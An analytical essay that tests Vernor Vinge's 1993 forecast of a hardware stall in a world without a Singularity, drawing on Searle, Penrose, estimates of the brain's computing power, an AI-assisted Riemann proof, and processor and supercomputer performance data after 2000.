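# Vinge's 1993 forecast of a hardware stall if the Singularity cannot happen

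## What Vinge predicted, and how he revised it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than human takes over technological progress. Older models of the future would fail beyond that point, because the minds inventing new technology would be more intelligent than the people trying to forecast it. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs in the 1950s, but the present meaning comes from Vernor Vinge, an American science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University from 1972 to 2000. According to *The Singularity*, a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he first used the word for the advent of superhuman intelligence on a conference panel in 1982.

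Vinge's best-known statement of the idea is a paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute ran on 30 and 31 March 1993. NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) records that the organisers wanted fresh thinking about the technologies space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Another keynote speaker was the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose estimates of computing power Vinge relied on. In most of the paper, Vinge argued that the Singularity was close. In one paragraph, he asked what the world would look like if it was never going to come. He forecast that, in that case, computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work behind better machines. Those years have passed, so the forecast can be checked, unlike most claims about the Singularity.

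### The passage of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: in a computer, in a large network together with its users, in people closely joined to their machines, or through biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Mainly because of that curve, he concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design still better machines. Better hardware would therefore make possible machines that could improve hardware further. Vinge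 expected hardware progress to stall if machines never began to do this.

Vinge made this forecast in a section headed "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", where he tried to imagine the "symptoms" we would see if the Singularity were not going to develop. Two possible reasons it might not develop came from well-known critics of machine intelligence. The philosopher John Searle had argued that running a program does not amount to understanding, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human thought does something no algorithm can do. Vinge called their arguments "widely respected" and did not try to answer them.

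A third reason came out of a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held in August 1992 under the title "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The participants had little sympathy for Searle or Penrose, and generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological material and that algorithms are central to them. They disagreed about the raw computing power of the brain. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of it. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge gave no head count for any camp, and his only reference for the workshop is a personal communication from Kurt Thearling,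 so his account is evidence of little more than what informed people found arguable in 1992.

Vinge wrote that if the brain really was that powerful, or if Penrose or Searle was right, "we might never see a Singularity". Instead, hardware performance curves would "begin to level off" in the early '00s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work" that the curves required. Humanity would have very powerful hardware but be unable to improve it further. Digital signal processing, the handling of sound, pictures and other measured signals, might become so good that it seemed analog, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

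In Vinge's account, chips stop improving because designing them becomes too much for people and the tools do not get clever enough to take over. The only physical obstacle in the passage is the computing power of the brain. Vinge named no limit on how small a transistor can get, how much heat a chip can shed or how much a factory can cost. He did not write out the steps between "no thinking machines" and "no better chips", but the rest of the paper makes them fairly clear. He observed that computer-aided design and symbolic mathematics programs already spared people most of the "low-level drudgery", and he expected automation to take over higher and higher jobs as the Singularity approached. If machines can never think, automation stops at some level of job. Each new generation of hardware is still more complex than the last, and the share of the work that only people can do keeps growing.

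Vinge hedged on whether the obstacles would prevent a Singularity, but not on whether hardware would stall without one. He wrote that an unexpectedly powerful brain "might" rule out a Singularity, and that in a world that never sees one, we "would" find the curves levelling off. He opened the next paragraph by asserting that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation gives too great a competitive advantage for any ban to hold. He therefore treated a Singularity that never happens as equivalent to one that cannot happen.

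Vinge gave no argument for dating the stall to the early 2000s. Those years fall just before or at the start of the period in which he expected the Singularity, so they were a sensible time to look for a stall, which would have been an early sign that the Singularity was not coming. But this does not explain why design work should become too much for its designers in 2002 rather than in 1995 or 2020.

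A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge dropped the references behind the high estimate of the neuron's power and shortened the statement of the cause. In the NASA text, people fail to automate the complexity of the design work that would "support the hardware trend curves"; in the magazine, they fail to automate the design work needed for "further hardware improvements". Read strictly, the first describes a failure to keep up with an existing rate of growth, and the second a failure to improve at all. But in both versions the curves only "begin" to level off in the early '00s, and hardware eventually reaches a point where nobody can push it further, so the choice between the two texts will not affect any grade.

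### Stent's golden age

Vinge pointed to Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley who published *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* in 1969, for a picture of the world after the stall. Stent's reasons for expecting progress to end were quite different from Vinge's. According to 1970 reviews by Dickerson and Delbruck, Stent held that progress depends on a "will to power", a drive to master the outside world that thrives on hardship. He thought progress brings economic security, which weakens that drive in each new generation until progress ends. He expected the change within a few decades and saw its first signs in the hippies around Berkeley. In Delbruck's summary, Stent comes closest to Vinge's reasoning when he doubts whether evolution equipped the human brain for the mathematics of the future.

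So Vinge kept Stent's end state but gave it a new cause: people still want to build faster computers but no longer can. He also cited Stent because they agreed on what would keep progress going. Vinge noted that, on page 137 of the book, Stent named the development of transhuman intelligence as something that would be enough to break the projection.

### From hardware design to software

Over the next fifteen years, Vinge repeatedly returned to the idea of a world without a Singularity, and he shifted the emphasis of his explanation from designing hardware to writing software.

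In *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001), the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick describes a talk Vinge gave to a San Diego computing society in February 1995. Vinge said a technology's overall trend is usually "a superposition of saturating curves", in which each component technology improves for a while and flattens, and then another takes over. He insisted that computing trends would continue for another three decades. On this view, one technology flattening on one measure is ordinary, and a stall of the kind he described in 1993 would have to show in the combined curve.

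The first real revision came in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the idea of the Singularity and Vinge replied to them. He proposed an exercise: pretend it is 2050, none of this has happened, and you have to write an essay on why it was obvious all along that it could not. The barrier that now seemed likeliest to him was one he named "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The Counterpoint holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware beneath it. In symbols, if *S* stands for software and *H* for hardware,

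*S* = *k* log *H*,

where *k* is a constant. When *H* doubles every two years, log *H* rises by the same fixed amount every two years, and *S* climbs in a straight line while the hardware explodes. Suppose a system runs on hardware with a rating of one thousand. Doubling its effectiveness takes a rating of one million, and doubling it again takes a million million. Vinge did not assert the principle as true and cheerfully called his own statement of it a "bungle", since he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

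The Counterpoint does not by itself imply a stall in hardware, because *H* can grow for ever in the formula, though with diminishing returns. It keeps the 1993 idea that complexity defeats human designers, but moves the complexity from the chip to the program. Elsewhere in the same replies, Vinge kept the older idea intact. Answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not bring a Singularity, because tools and design problems would grow so complex that progress as a whole would level off. He again referred to Stent's golden age.

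Vinge also changed the sign to watch for, to how programmers build systems. Disasters in large software projects would be weak evidence, since some would happen on any path. If programmers kept using deterministic engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they came to use non-deterministic, biological approaches on very powerful hardware, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe the way we describe animals.

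Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, placed a correction beside the original passage, in notes dated 2003 that accompany a later reprint of the magazine essay. The paragraph on the hardware stall, he wrote, "misses what I think is the strongest argument" against the Singularity, which is that even with enough raw power, people might be unable to organise the parts to produce superhuman behaviour. He left the old forecast unchanged, including its early-2000s date, and still thought 2005 to 2030 a reasonable range for the Singularity. But if software is the obstacle, the absence of a Singularity no longer implies a hardware stall. Hardware could in principle keep improving for decades without any machine becoming superhumanly intelligent.

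In an April talk to USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Vinge (2005) laid out several futures for Moore's law. In one, which he called "Legacy Software Forever", exponential growth in hardware levels off, either because hardware engineers run out of inventiveness or because software engineers find that they cannot manage complexity above a certain limit. In the second case, programs bloat, enormous projects fail, and eventually research in physics and materials science falters for lack of good software. Large, simple structures such as memory chips and signal-processing logic would very likely keep improving after other hardware had stopped. This is recognisably the 1993 forecast, including the part about signal processing, but it no longer gives a date for the stall, and poor software would hold back the science behind chips rather than their design.

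He gave a shorter list of symptoms that September, at the Accelerating Change conference. Besides failing projects, Vinge (2005) named hardware demand that does not keep up with Moore's law, and software "insufficient to support radical hardware R&D". The symptom about demand was new, and he soon put it first. The one about software is the closest he came in later years to the original cause.

By February 2007, Vinge's argument rested mainly on the failure of projects meant to exploit new hardware. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which such projects fail so badly that their owners can only abandon them. Buyers then have no use for faster machines, so manufacturers slow their schedules. Moore's law fails "even though physical barriers to further improvement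 may not be evident". Materials research then stagnates, partly because researchers lack new generations of computers to work with. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, mentions troubled projects at the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control as failures of this kind that had already happened.

In this account, as in 1993, human failure to handle complexity, not physics, eventually causes hardware to stall, but chips now stop improving because nobody wants better ones. The timing is also looser. Vinge set a scene in 2040, with elderly nerds in retirement homes asking what happened to the Singularity, but he gave no date for the stall itself. Stent's golden age had become only the happiest of three possible sequels, and Vinge thought a cycle of disasters and recoveries much more plausible.

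Vinge still called the Singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. In a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he again stood by 2030 and thought Moore's law could continue for some time if demand held up, which required software people to make good use of the hardware. In July 2010, Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that computing had reached petaflops, a million billion operations per second, and seemed to be on track with the hardware side of Moravec's picture. By his own reading, the warning sign had not appeared in the early 2000s.

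### Four parts to grade

The revisions are of limited use in grading the forecast. Vinge offered them as scenarios, ways of deciding what to watch for, and a scenario without a date for its stall can hardly fail. The version of 1993 is the one that took a risk, and it has four parts:

- the condition: there will never be a Singularity;
- the outcome: hardware performance curves begin to level off, with growth slowing at first and eventually stopping;
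- the date: the levelling off begins in the early 2000s;
- the cause: people cannot automate the design work that further improvement requires.

Together they make a conditional forecast, of the form "if A, then B", which makes no claim about B when A is false. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that without treatment the fever will last a week. The patient takes the medicine and is well the next morning. The quick recovery doesn't show that the doctor was wrong, but it also gives little reason to think the doctor was right, because nobody saw how long the fever would have lasted untreated. Only an untreated patient who recovered overnight would refute the prediction.

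Likewise, hardware that kept improving at its old pace through the 2000s would refute Vinge only if the Singularity never comes, because he expected steady improvement if it does. Someone who trusts the forecast can take the absence of a stall as a sign that the Singularity is possible, while someone already sure that it is impossible should conclude that the forecast was wrong. Hardware data cannot settle which of them is right. The arrival of a Singularity would show at once that it is possible, but its failure to arrive by any given date cannot prove that it never will.

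We can already check the other parts of the forecast. Historical records cover whether and when hardware growth slowed or stopped, and how far design automation progressed. Design automation needs a separate check because a slowdown caused by heat or cost would match the outcome Vinge predicted without supporting his reason for it. We can also ask whether a stall would follow if the Singularity could not happen.

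## Whether the objections to machine intelligence imply a hardware stall

An objection to machine intelligence implies a hardware stall only if it would also keep machines from taking over chip design. Vinge did not check this. He attached the same forecast to Searle's objection, Penrose's objection and the possibility that neurons are more powerful than expected, although the three concern quite different things.

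### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle focused on programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although this isn't stated in the story. Some researchers held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it with a thought experiment.

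Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. An English rulebook tells him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch "the story," another "the questions," and the symbols he returns "the answers." The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

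The best-known response, the systems reply, holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head now contains two systems, and that the man's failure to understand Chinese does not prove that the other system fails to understand it. Searle thinks this begs the question, because it assumes that the second system understands. But he assumes that nothing inside a man can understand what the man himself does not, which his opponents deny.

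The forecast does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because both sides agree about the room's output. Suppose the people outside pass in specifications for a processor, and the rulebook is good enough to produce the layouts that the best engineers would have produced. Searle would deny that anything in the room understood electronics, but the chips would work just as well. He likewise holds that an adding machine adds correctly without understanding anything, and that water pipes and valves simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron, would give the right answers without any understanding. He also has "no objection" to what he calls weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

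Searle only supposes that someone could write the rulebook, so his argument is not evidence for or against machines being able to design chips. It might still rule out one kind of Singularity, since Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake" as well as superhumanly intelligent. If being awake is essential and Searle's argument is sound, programs alone will never bring the Singularity, but hardware need not stall, because unconscious programs could go on improving it indefinitely. If superhuman performance is enough, his argument does not rule out the Singularity and so gives no reason to expect a stall.

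### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's objection is a bigger problem for machine designers, because he denies that a computer could even behave as a thinking person does. He first made the case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the book Vinge cited, and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, and a program that generates mathematical truths corresponds to such a system. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, we can construct a sentence *G*(*F*) that is true but has no proof in *F*. In effect, *G*(*F*) states that *F* is consistent, meaning that no derivation in *F* ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Penrose, like the philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, draws a conclusion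 about minds:

1. Suppose that some formal system *F* captures every method by which human mathematicians can establish truths.
2. Mathematicians can see that their methods are sound, so they can see that *F* is consistent.
3. They can therefore see that *G*(*F*) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, *F* cannot prove *G*(*F*).
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish something that *F* cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

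The argument would work for any *F*, so no program could capture human mathematical understanding.

The weak point is step 2. The philosopher Chalmers (1995) pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that a system that captured our reasoning might be as complicated as the brain itself. Mathematicians could trust each step they take and still be unable to see that such an enormous program never goes wrong. Gödel's theorem leads us to expect this, because if we are a consistent system *F*, we can prove that *G*(*F*) is true *if* *F* is consistent, but we cannot prove that *F* is consistent. In his reply to critics, Penrose (1996) accepted that this was logically possible and noted that Gödel had been unable to rule it out. But he found it far-fetched, because he could not see how natural selection or deliberate construction would produce such an algorithm.

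Penrose also had a newer argument that avoids step 2. A mathematician supposes that *F* captures her reasoning. She trusts her reasoning, so on that supposition *F* is sound. So is the larger system *F*′, which consists of *F* plus the statement that *F* captures her reasoning, and therefore *G*(*F*′) is true. She reached this conclusion using only her own reasoning and the supposition. *F*′ contains both, so it should be able to prove *G*(*F*′), but it cannot. The supposition must therefore be false.

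Chalmers thought this argument much better, but blamed the contradiction on a different assumption, that the mathematician is certain of her own consistency. Following a suggestion from Daryl McCullough, he considered a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, she would also be aware of believing it, and her beliefs would contradict each other. Since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she does not believe it. But that is the sentence itself, so she now believes it and is inconsistent. The same contradiction arises for any reasoner who can do arithmetic and is certain of its own consistency, whether or not it is a computer. We should therefore give up the certainty, and can keep the idea that a program captures our reasoning.

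Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if the mathematician's certainty covers only statements that some particular computation never halts, since Chalmers's sentence is not of that kind. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that the argument requires notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability. In a formal system with such notions, he proved Gödel's more cautious conclusion, which allows for a mechanical mind: either no machine can capture the mind, or there are mathematical questions that nobody can ever settle.

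In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that a formal system can establish its own consistency, and says this dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument. He gives a procedure that takes any derivation in standard arithmetic and constructs a proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, and standard arithmetic can verify that the procedure always works. This weakens the idea that a machine cannot establish its own reliability. But Artemov accepts that the single sentence Gödel used remains unprovable, and Penrose's steps rely on that sentence.

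Even if Penrose is right and the theorem implies that people can reach some truths a given machine cannot, a chip design is unlikely to depend on one of them. A digital circuit has a finite number of states, so a machine can in principle check them all to determine whether the circuit ever reaches a faulty one. The search may take longer than the age of the universe, but that is a practical limit, and human engineers face it too.

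Penrose would answer that mathematics is only where the gap is easiest to prove. He thinks evolution favoured a general quality of understanding that no computation has. People presumably use it when they choose an architecture or notice that a specification makes no sense. He wrote in 1996 that sensitive enough questioning would, in most cases, eventually reveal that a computer lacked it. If so, automation might stop short of jobs that require understanding, much as Vinge expected. But this conclusion also assumes that better chips require the kind of understanding machines lack, and Gödel's theorem does not show that.

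### What the Riemann proof adds

We now have better evidence of what machines can do without this quality, if they do lack it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to the mathematician Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement.

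This does not refute the Gödel argument. Lean has fixed rules, so the proof lies inside a formal system, and Gödel's theorem allows a machine to find any theorem of such a system. No machine has proved its own Gödel sentence. But the result counts heavily against what Penrose expected in practice. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a certain computation never halts, and Penrose restricted his argument to statements of that class. In 1996, he assumed a robot that could do mathematics at or above the human level only in order to derive a contradiction. He also doubted that anyone could deliberately construct an algorithm with the full range of human mathematical insight. Claude may not have that full range, but it helped to settle a question that had been open for more than a century and a half.

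One answer open to a defender of Penrose is that Claude produced a proof without understanding it, and gave nobody else any understanding either. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. This may save Penrose's view of understanding, but it doesn't support the forecast of a hardware stall, because people who buy a processor want it to run and don't mind if nobody can explain its layout.

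The other answer is that people supplied the understanding. Human mathematicians developed the theory that Claude learned from, and Alpöge guided the approach. Penrose made a similar point in 1996 about computers that give stored answers, saying that whoever stores the correct answers needs to understand the questions. This answer is better for a believer in the stall, because it keeps a human in the process whose capacity could run out. But by Alpöge's own account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the human share of very difficult work can evidently become quite small.

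Penrose's more recent statements all predate the proof. In *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* (2019), he used examples from chess and mathematics to argue that conscious understanding is essentially distinct from computation. In a 2024 conversation in FQxI's *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he still held that consciousness goes beyond computable physics.

### The computing power of the brain

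The remaining obstacle is that the brain may be more powerful than most estimates suggest, because they treat a neuron as a fairly simple device that adds up incoming signals and either fires or does not. For the minority view at the 1992 workshop, Vinge cited Michael Conrad and colleagues (1989) on artificial brains, and Steen Rasmussen and colleagues (1991), who modelled computation in the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding inside a cell. If the molecules of that scaffolding process information, each neuron is more like a computer than a switch. A powerful enough computer could still imitate such neurons, but no amount of ordinary computing would reproduce the non-computable physics that Penrose looks for in the same structures.

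The majority relied on Moravec, who avoided the question of what happens inside a neuron. In his VISION-21 paper, *The Universal Robot*, he compared the retina's detection of edges and motion with computer-vision programs that do the same job. He estimated that matching the retina takes a billion calculations per second, about the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer. Scaling up to the whole brain gave him ten trillion (10¹³) per second.

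Moravec's method is a good defence against the objection that single neurons are powerful computers, at least in the retina. A billion operations per second reproduce the retina's useful output, however much computing goes on inside its cells. Scaling that figure up to the whole brain is the weak step, since the rest of the brain may make better use of its molecules than the retina does. Later estimates have remained very uncertain. In a 2020 survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (floating-point arithmetic operations per second) would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. Matching a brain ten billion times as powerful as a Cray 2 would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is well above Carlsmith's central figure but within the range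 he left open.

### A race between machines and designers

A more powerful brain does not by itself stop anyone from building better chips. The most natural link to a hardware stall is timing. Human designers, with the tools they have, can cope with the growing complexity of hardware only until some date. If machines can take over the design work by then, hardware keeps improving and the Singularity follows. Otherwise hardware progress levels off, and machines may never be able to take over, because they needed better hardware to do so.

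The result depends on how far machines had to go in 1992. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a rate people often quoted at the time, a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, or fifteen years, and a ten-billionfold increase takes about 33 doublings, or fifty years. Moravec described slower growth, a thousandfold every twenty years, or a doubling every two years.

| Shortfall in 1992 | Doublings | Parity at 18 months per doubling | Parity at 2 years per doubling |
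|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (optimistic minority) | 10 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 10,000 (Moravec, from a Cray 2) | 13 | 2012 | 2019 |
| 1,000,000 (Moravec, from an average computer) | 20 | 2022 | 2032 |
| 10,000,000,000 (powerful neurons) | 33 | 2042 | 2058 |

These dates create a problem for Vinge. He expected designers without thinking machines to run into trouble in the early 2000s, and every date in the table is later than that. If machines had to match the brain before they could take over from the designers, they would arrive too late even on the most optimistic estimate, and Vinge should have predicted a stall however powerful a neuron is. Instead he expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030.

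Vinge could reply that machines help long before they match the brain's power, which fits his remarks about automation moving up to higher and higher jobs. Ten years of doubling every eighteen months multiplies computing power by about a hundred. On the optimistic estimate, the largest machines would have had a tenth of the brain's power by 2002 and might have been taking over much of an engineer's work. If neurons are far more powerful than that estimate assumes, the same machines would have had a hundred-millionth of the brain's power.

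A discovery that neurons are far more powerful than expected would not make a design program running in 2002 any worse at placing transistors. It would matter only for the parts of the job in which engineers use that extra power, and raw power is a poor guide to which parts those are. Moravec noted that average computers of his day were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas such as chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. If neurons are as powerful as Conrad and Rasmussen suspected, computers had reached grandmaster level at chess with a tiny fraction of a grandmaster's computing power.

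A powerful brain leads to a stall only if human designers were close to their limit around 2000 and the work they could not hand over to machines required the brain's full capacity. Vinge argued for neither condition. Without a stall, a shortfall of ten orders of magnitude only delays parity to the middle of this century. The levelling off would therefore have to be the cause of a world without a Singularity, whereas Vinge presented it as a symptom.

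### Superhuman intelligence without thinking machines

Vinge's inference has another gap, because he himself gave four routes to superhuman intelligence and only one was a computer that thinks. The others start from people. He called using computers to improve human abilities "intelligence amplification", and thought it very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He also suggested that the Internet and its users together might bring about the Singularity first.

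Searle's argument does not rule out these routes. A person with a computer link in the brain still has a brain, and so do the users of a network. Even for wholly artificial minds, Searle objects only to the claim that running a program is sufficient for thinking. He accepts that a man-made machine with the right causal powers could think, and he considers it an empirical question whether materials other than neurons could provide them. Penrose's argument does not rule out these routes either. If human brains have a non-computable ingredient, then a team of people with good software has it too, and so would a person whose brain biologists had improved. Even if a network of people is not itself a mind and so cannot "wake up", it could still design a better chip.

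The objection that neurons are computationally powerful is even weaker against a partnership between humans and machines, because powerful neurons make the human contribution more valuable. A ten-billionfold shortfall in hardware is a serious problem for replacing the brain but a much smaller one for assisting it.

One of Vinge's recommended projects for amplifying human intelligence was software that combines human intuition with a computer's speed in searching for the best solution to a problem. Chip designers face many such problems. If these partnerships kept improving, or if biology produced more capable engineers, hardware could continue to advance even if no machine ever understood anything. A stall would follow only if amplification failed as well, and the critics of machine intelligence gave no reason to expect that.

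## Whether hardware performance levelled off after 2000

The speed of a single processor levelled off almost exactly when Vinge expected hardware performance to do so. Transistor counts kept growing, and growth in the performance of the largest computers slowed later and much less. Vinge wrote of "hardware performance curves" in general, so we have to check whether growth stopped, slowed or continued on each of several curves.

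### The speed of one processor

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Thompson (2020), who studies the economics of computing at MIT, gives clock speeds of 25 megahertz (25 million steps a second) for a processor from 1985 and 3 gigahertz (3 billion) for one from 2002, which is growth of about 32 per cent a year. At that rate, processors would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018, but they ran at 4 gigahertz. A few desktop chips can now exceed 6 gigahertz in short bursts, which is growth of only about 3 per cent a year since 2002.

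A processor can also get faster by doing more in each step, so clock speed understates progress. Hennessy (2020) plots the best score each year for a single core (one complete processor) on a standard set of programs, using a series from the computer architecture textbook he wrote with David Patterson. Thompson's yearly rates match the textbook's: 52 per cent from 1994 to 2003, 23 per cent to 2011, 12 per cent to 2015 and 4 per cent to 2018. Compounded from 2003 to 2018, the later rates made a core about nine times faster, whereas the 52 per cent rate would have made it more than 500 times faster.

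The programmer Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, found nearly the same break. He estimated that mainstream CPU speed rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, also 52 per cent a year, and then by about 21 per cent a year until 2012.

### Why clock speeds stalled

Each time a transistor switches, it moves a small electric charge, and this takes energy. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

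*P* ≈ *C* · *V*² · *f*,

where *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the circuit holds per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency.

In the early 1970s, Robert Dennard of IBM worked out what happens when a manufacturer shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage in proportion. Suppose the new transistor is 0.7 times as long and as wide as the old one. It takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value, its voltage also falls to 0.7, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast. The power per transistor becomes

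0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

Under Dennard scaling, a chip could hold twice as many transistors, each using half the power, so its total power use stayed the same. Each transistor also switched 1.4 times as fast, so the chip did 2.8 times as much switching without getting hotter. This is why manufacturers could raise clock speeds for decades.

Now suppose the manufacturer makes the same shrink but keeps the voltage fixed. The power per transistor is

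0.7 × 1² × 1.4 ≈ 1,

so each transistor uses as much power as before and there are twice as many of them. The same patch of silicon gives off twice the heat, and after five such shrinks it would give off 32 times as much. To keep the heat constant, the designer would have to run the new chip at 0.7 times the old clock speed. The gain from the shrink would then be a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.8.

The second case is close to what happened. A transistor leaks some current even when it is switched off, and the leak grows steeply as designers lower its switching voltage, so they could not keep lowering that voltage. The Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of Dennard scaling, in which voltage fell as transistors shrank, to about 2004. *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends*, a teaching note from Gustavus Adolphus College,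 puts the gain in switching per unit of energy at 2.8 times per generation before the change and 2 times after it, which is just enough to run twice as many transistors at the same clock speed without using more power. A keynote talk quoted by insideHPC puts the later figure at only 1.3. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) names power as the main reason clock speeds stalled.

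### The turn to parallel chips

Intel had planned to release Tejas, a faster single-core successor to its Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk in 2005. In May 2004, eWeek reported that Intel had cancelled both and would bring forward chips with two cores on one piece of silicon. An Intel spokesman denied that engineering difficulties were the cause, according to IT World Canada, but other reports said both chips used even more power than Prescott, the Pentium 4 that Intel had released earlier that year. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to the difficulty of making high-frequency chips and their power consumption.

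Later events favour the second explanation. Before the end of the year Intel also dropped its planned top-speed Pentium 4, leaving a 3.8-gigahertz chip as its fastest. Gruener noted at the time, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, that this ended a 25-year run in which the company had raised clock speeds more than 750-fold.

The power formula explains the appeal of two cores. If a core's clock speed and voltage are both reduced to 0.8 of their original values, its power falls to 0.8³ of the original, or about half. Two such cores use about the same power as the original core and together do 1.6 times as much work.

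Extra cores speed up a program only if a programmer can divide the work between them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Slower growth in single-core speed therefore mattered to ordinary users, whose old programs no longer got much faster with each new computer. It mattered much less for scientific simulation, graphics and, later, machine learning, where the same calculation repeats over huge amounts of data.

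Graphics processors suit that kind of work because they have many simple arithmetic units. Manufacturers designed them to draw images, and researchers have increasingly used them for machine learning since about 2010. Google built its tensor processing units specifically for the matrix calculations in machine learning.

The extra cores need transistors, and transistor counts kept growing. In *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, Jani (2021) traces them from 2,300 on the Intel 4004 of 1971 to 54 billion on Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor of 2020. That is a doubling every two years, as Moore's law predicts. In *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp found that AMD's 19-billion-transistor Epyc processors also fit the exponential trend, and expected the additional transistors to go into more cores. But the largest chips overstate progress. Hennessy shows that Intel's processors fell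 about tenfold behind Moore's law, and that the cost of each transistor improved even more slowly because factories have become so expensive.

### Supercomputers and the price of computing

We would expect the stall in clock speed to matter least for supercomputers, because parallel machines can use many slower cores. The TOP500 list has ranked the 500 fastest known machines twice a year since June 1993. It uses a benchmark called Linpack, which times a machine as it solves a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, with numbers of about sixteen decimal digits.

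The first leader of the TOP500 list of supercomputers was a CM-5 at Los Alamos, at 59.7 gigaflop/s (billion FLOP/s), according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. By late 1999 the leader on the list was ASCI Red at 2,380 gigaflop/s, so the record had grown by almost 80 per cent a year. It then roughly doubled every year until June 2008, when Roadrunner became the first machine to pass a petaflop/s (a million gigaflop/s), as R&D World recounts. Since then it has grown by an average of about 53 per cent a year. Growth therefore sped up during the years in which Vinge expected a stall, and later slowed to about the rate at which single cores had improved in the 1990s.

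Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines also slowed late. Their combined speed rose from a little over one teraflop/s (a thousand gigaflop/s) in 1993 to 293 teraflop/s in November 2002, or about 80 per cent a year. From then until November 2026 it rose by an average of about 59 per cent a year.

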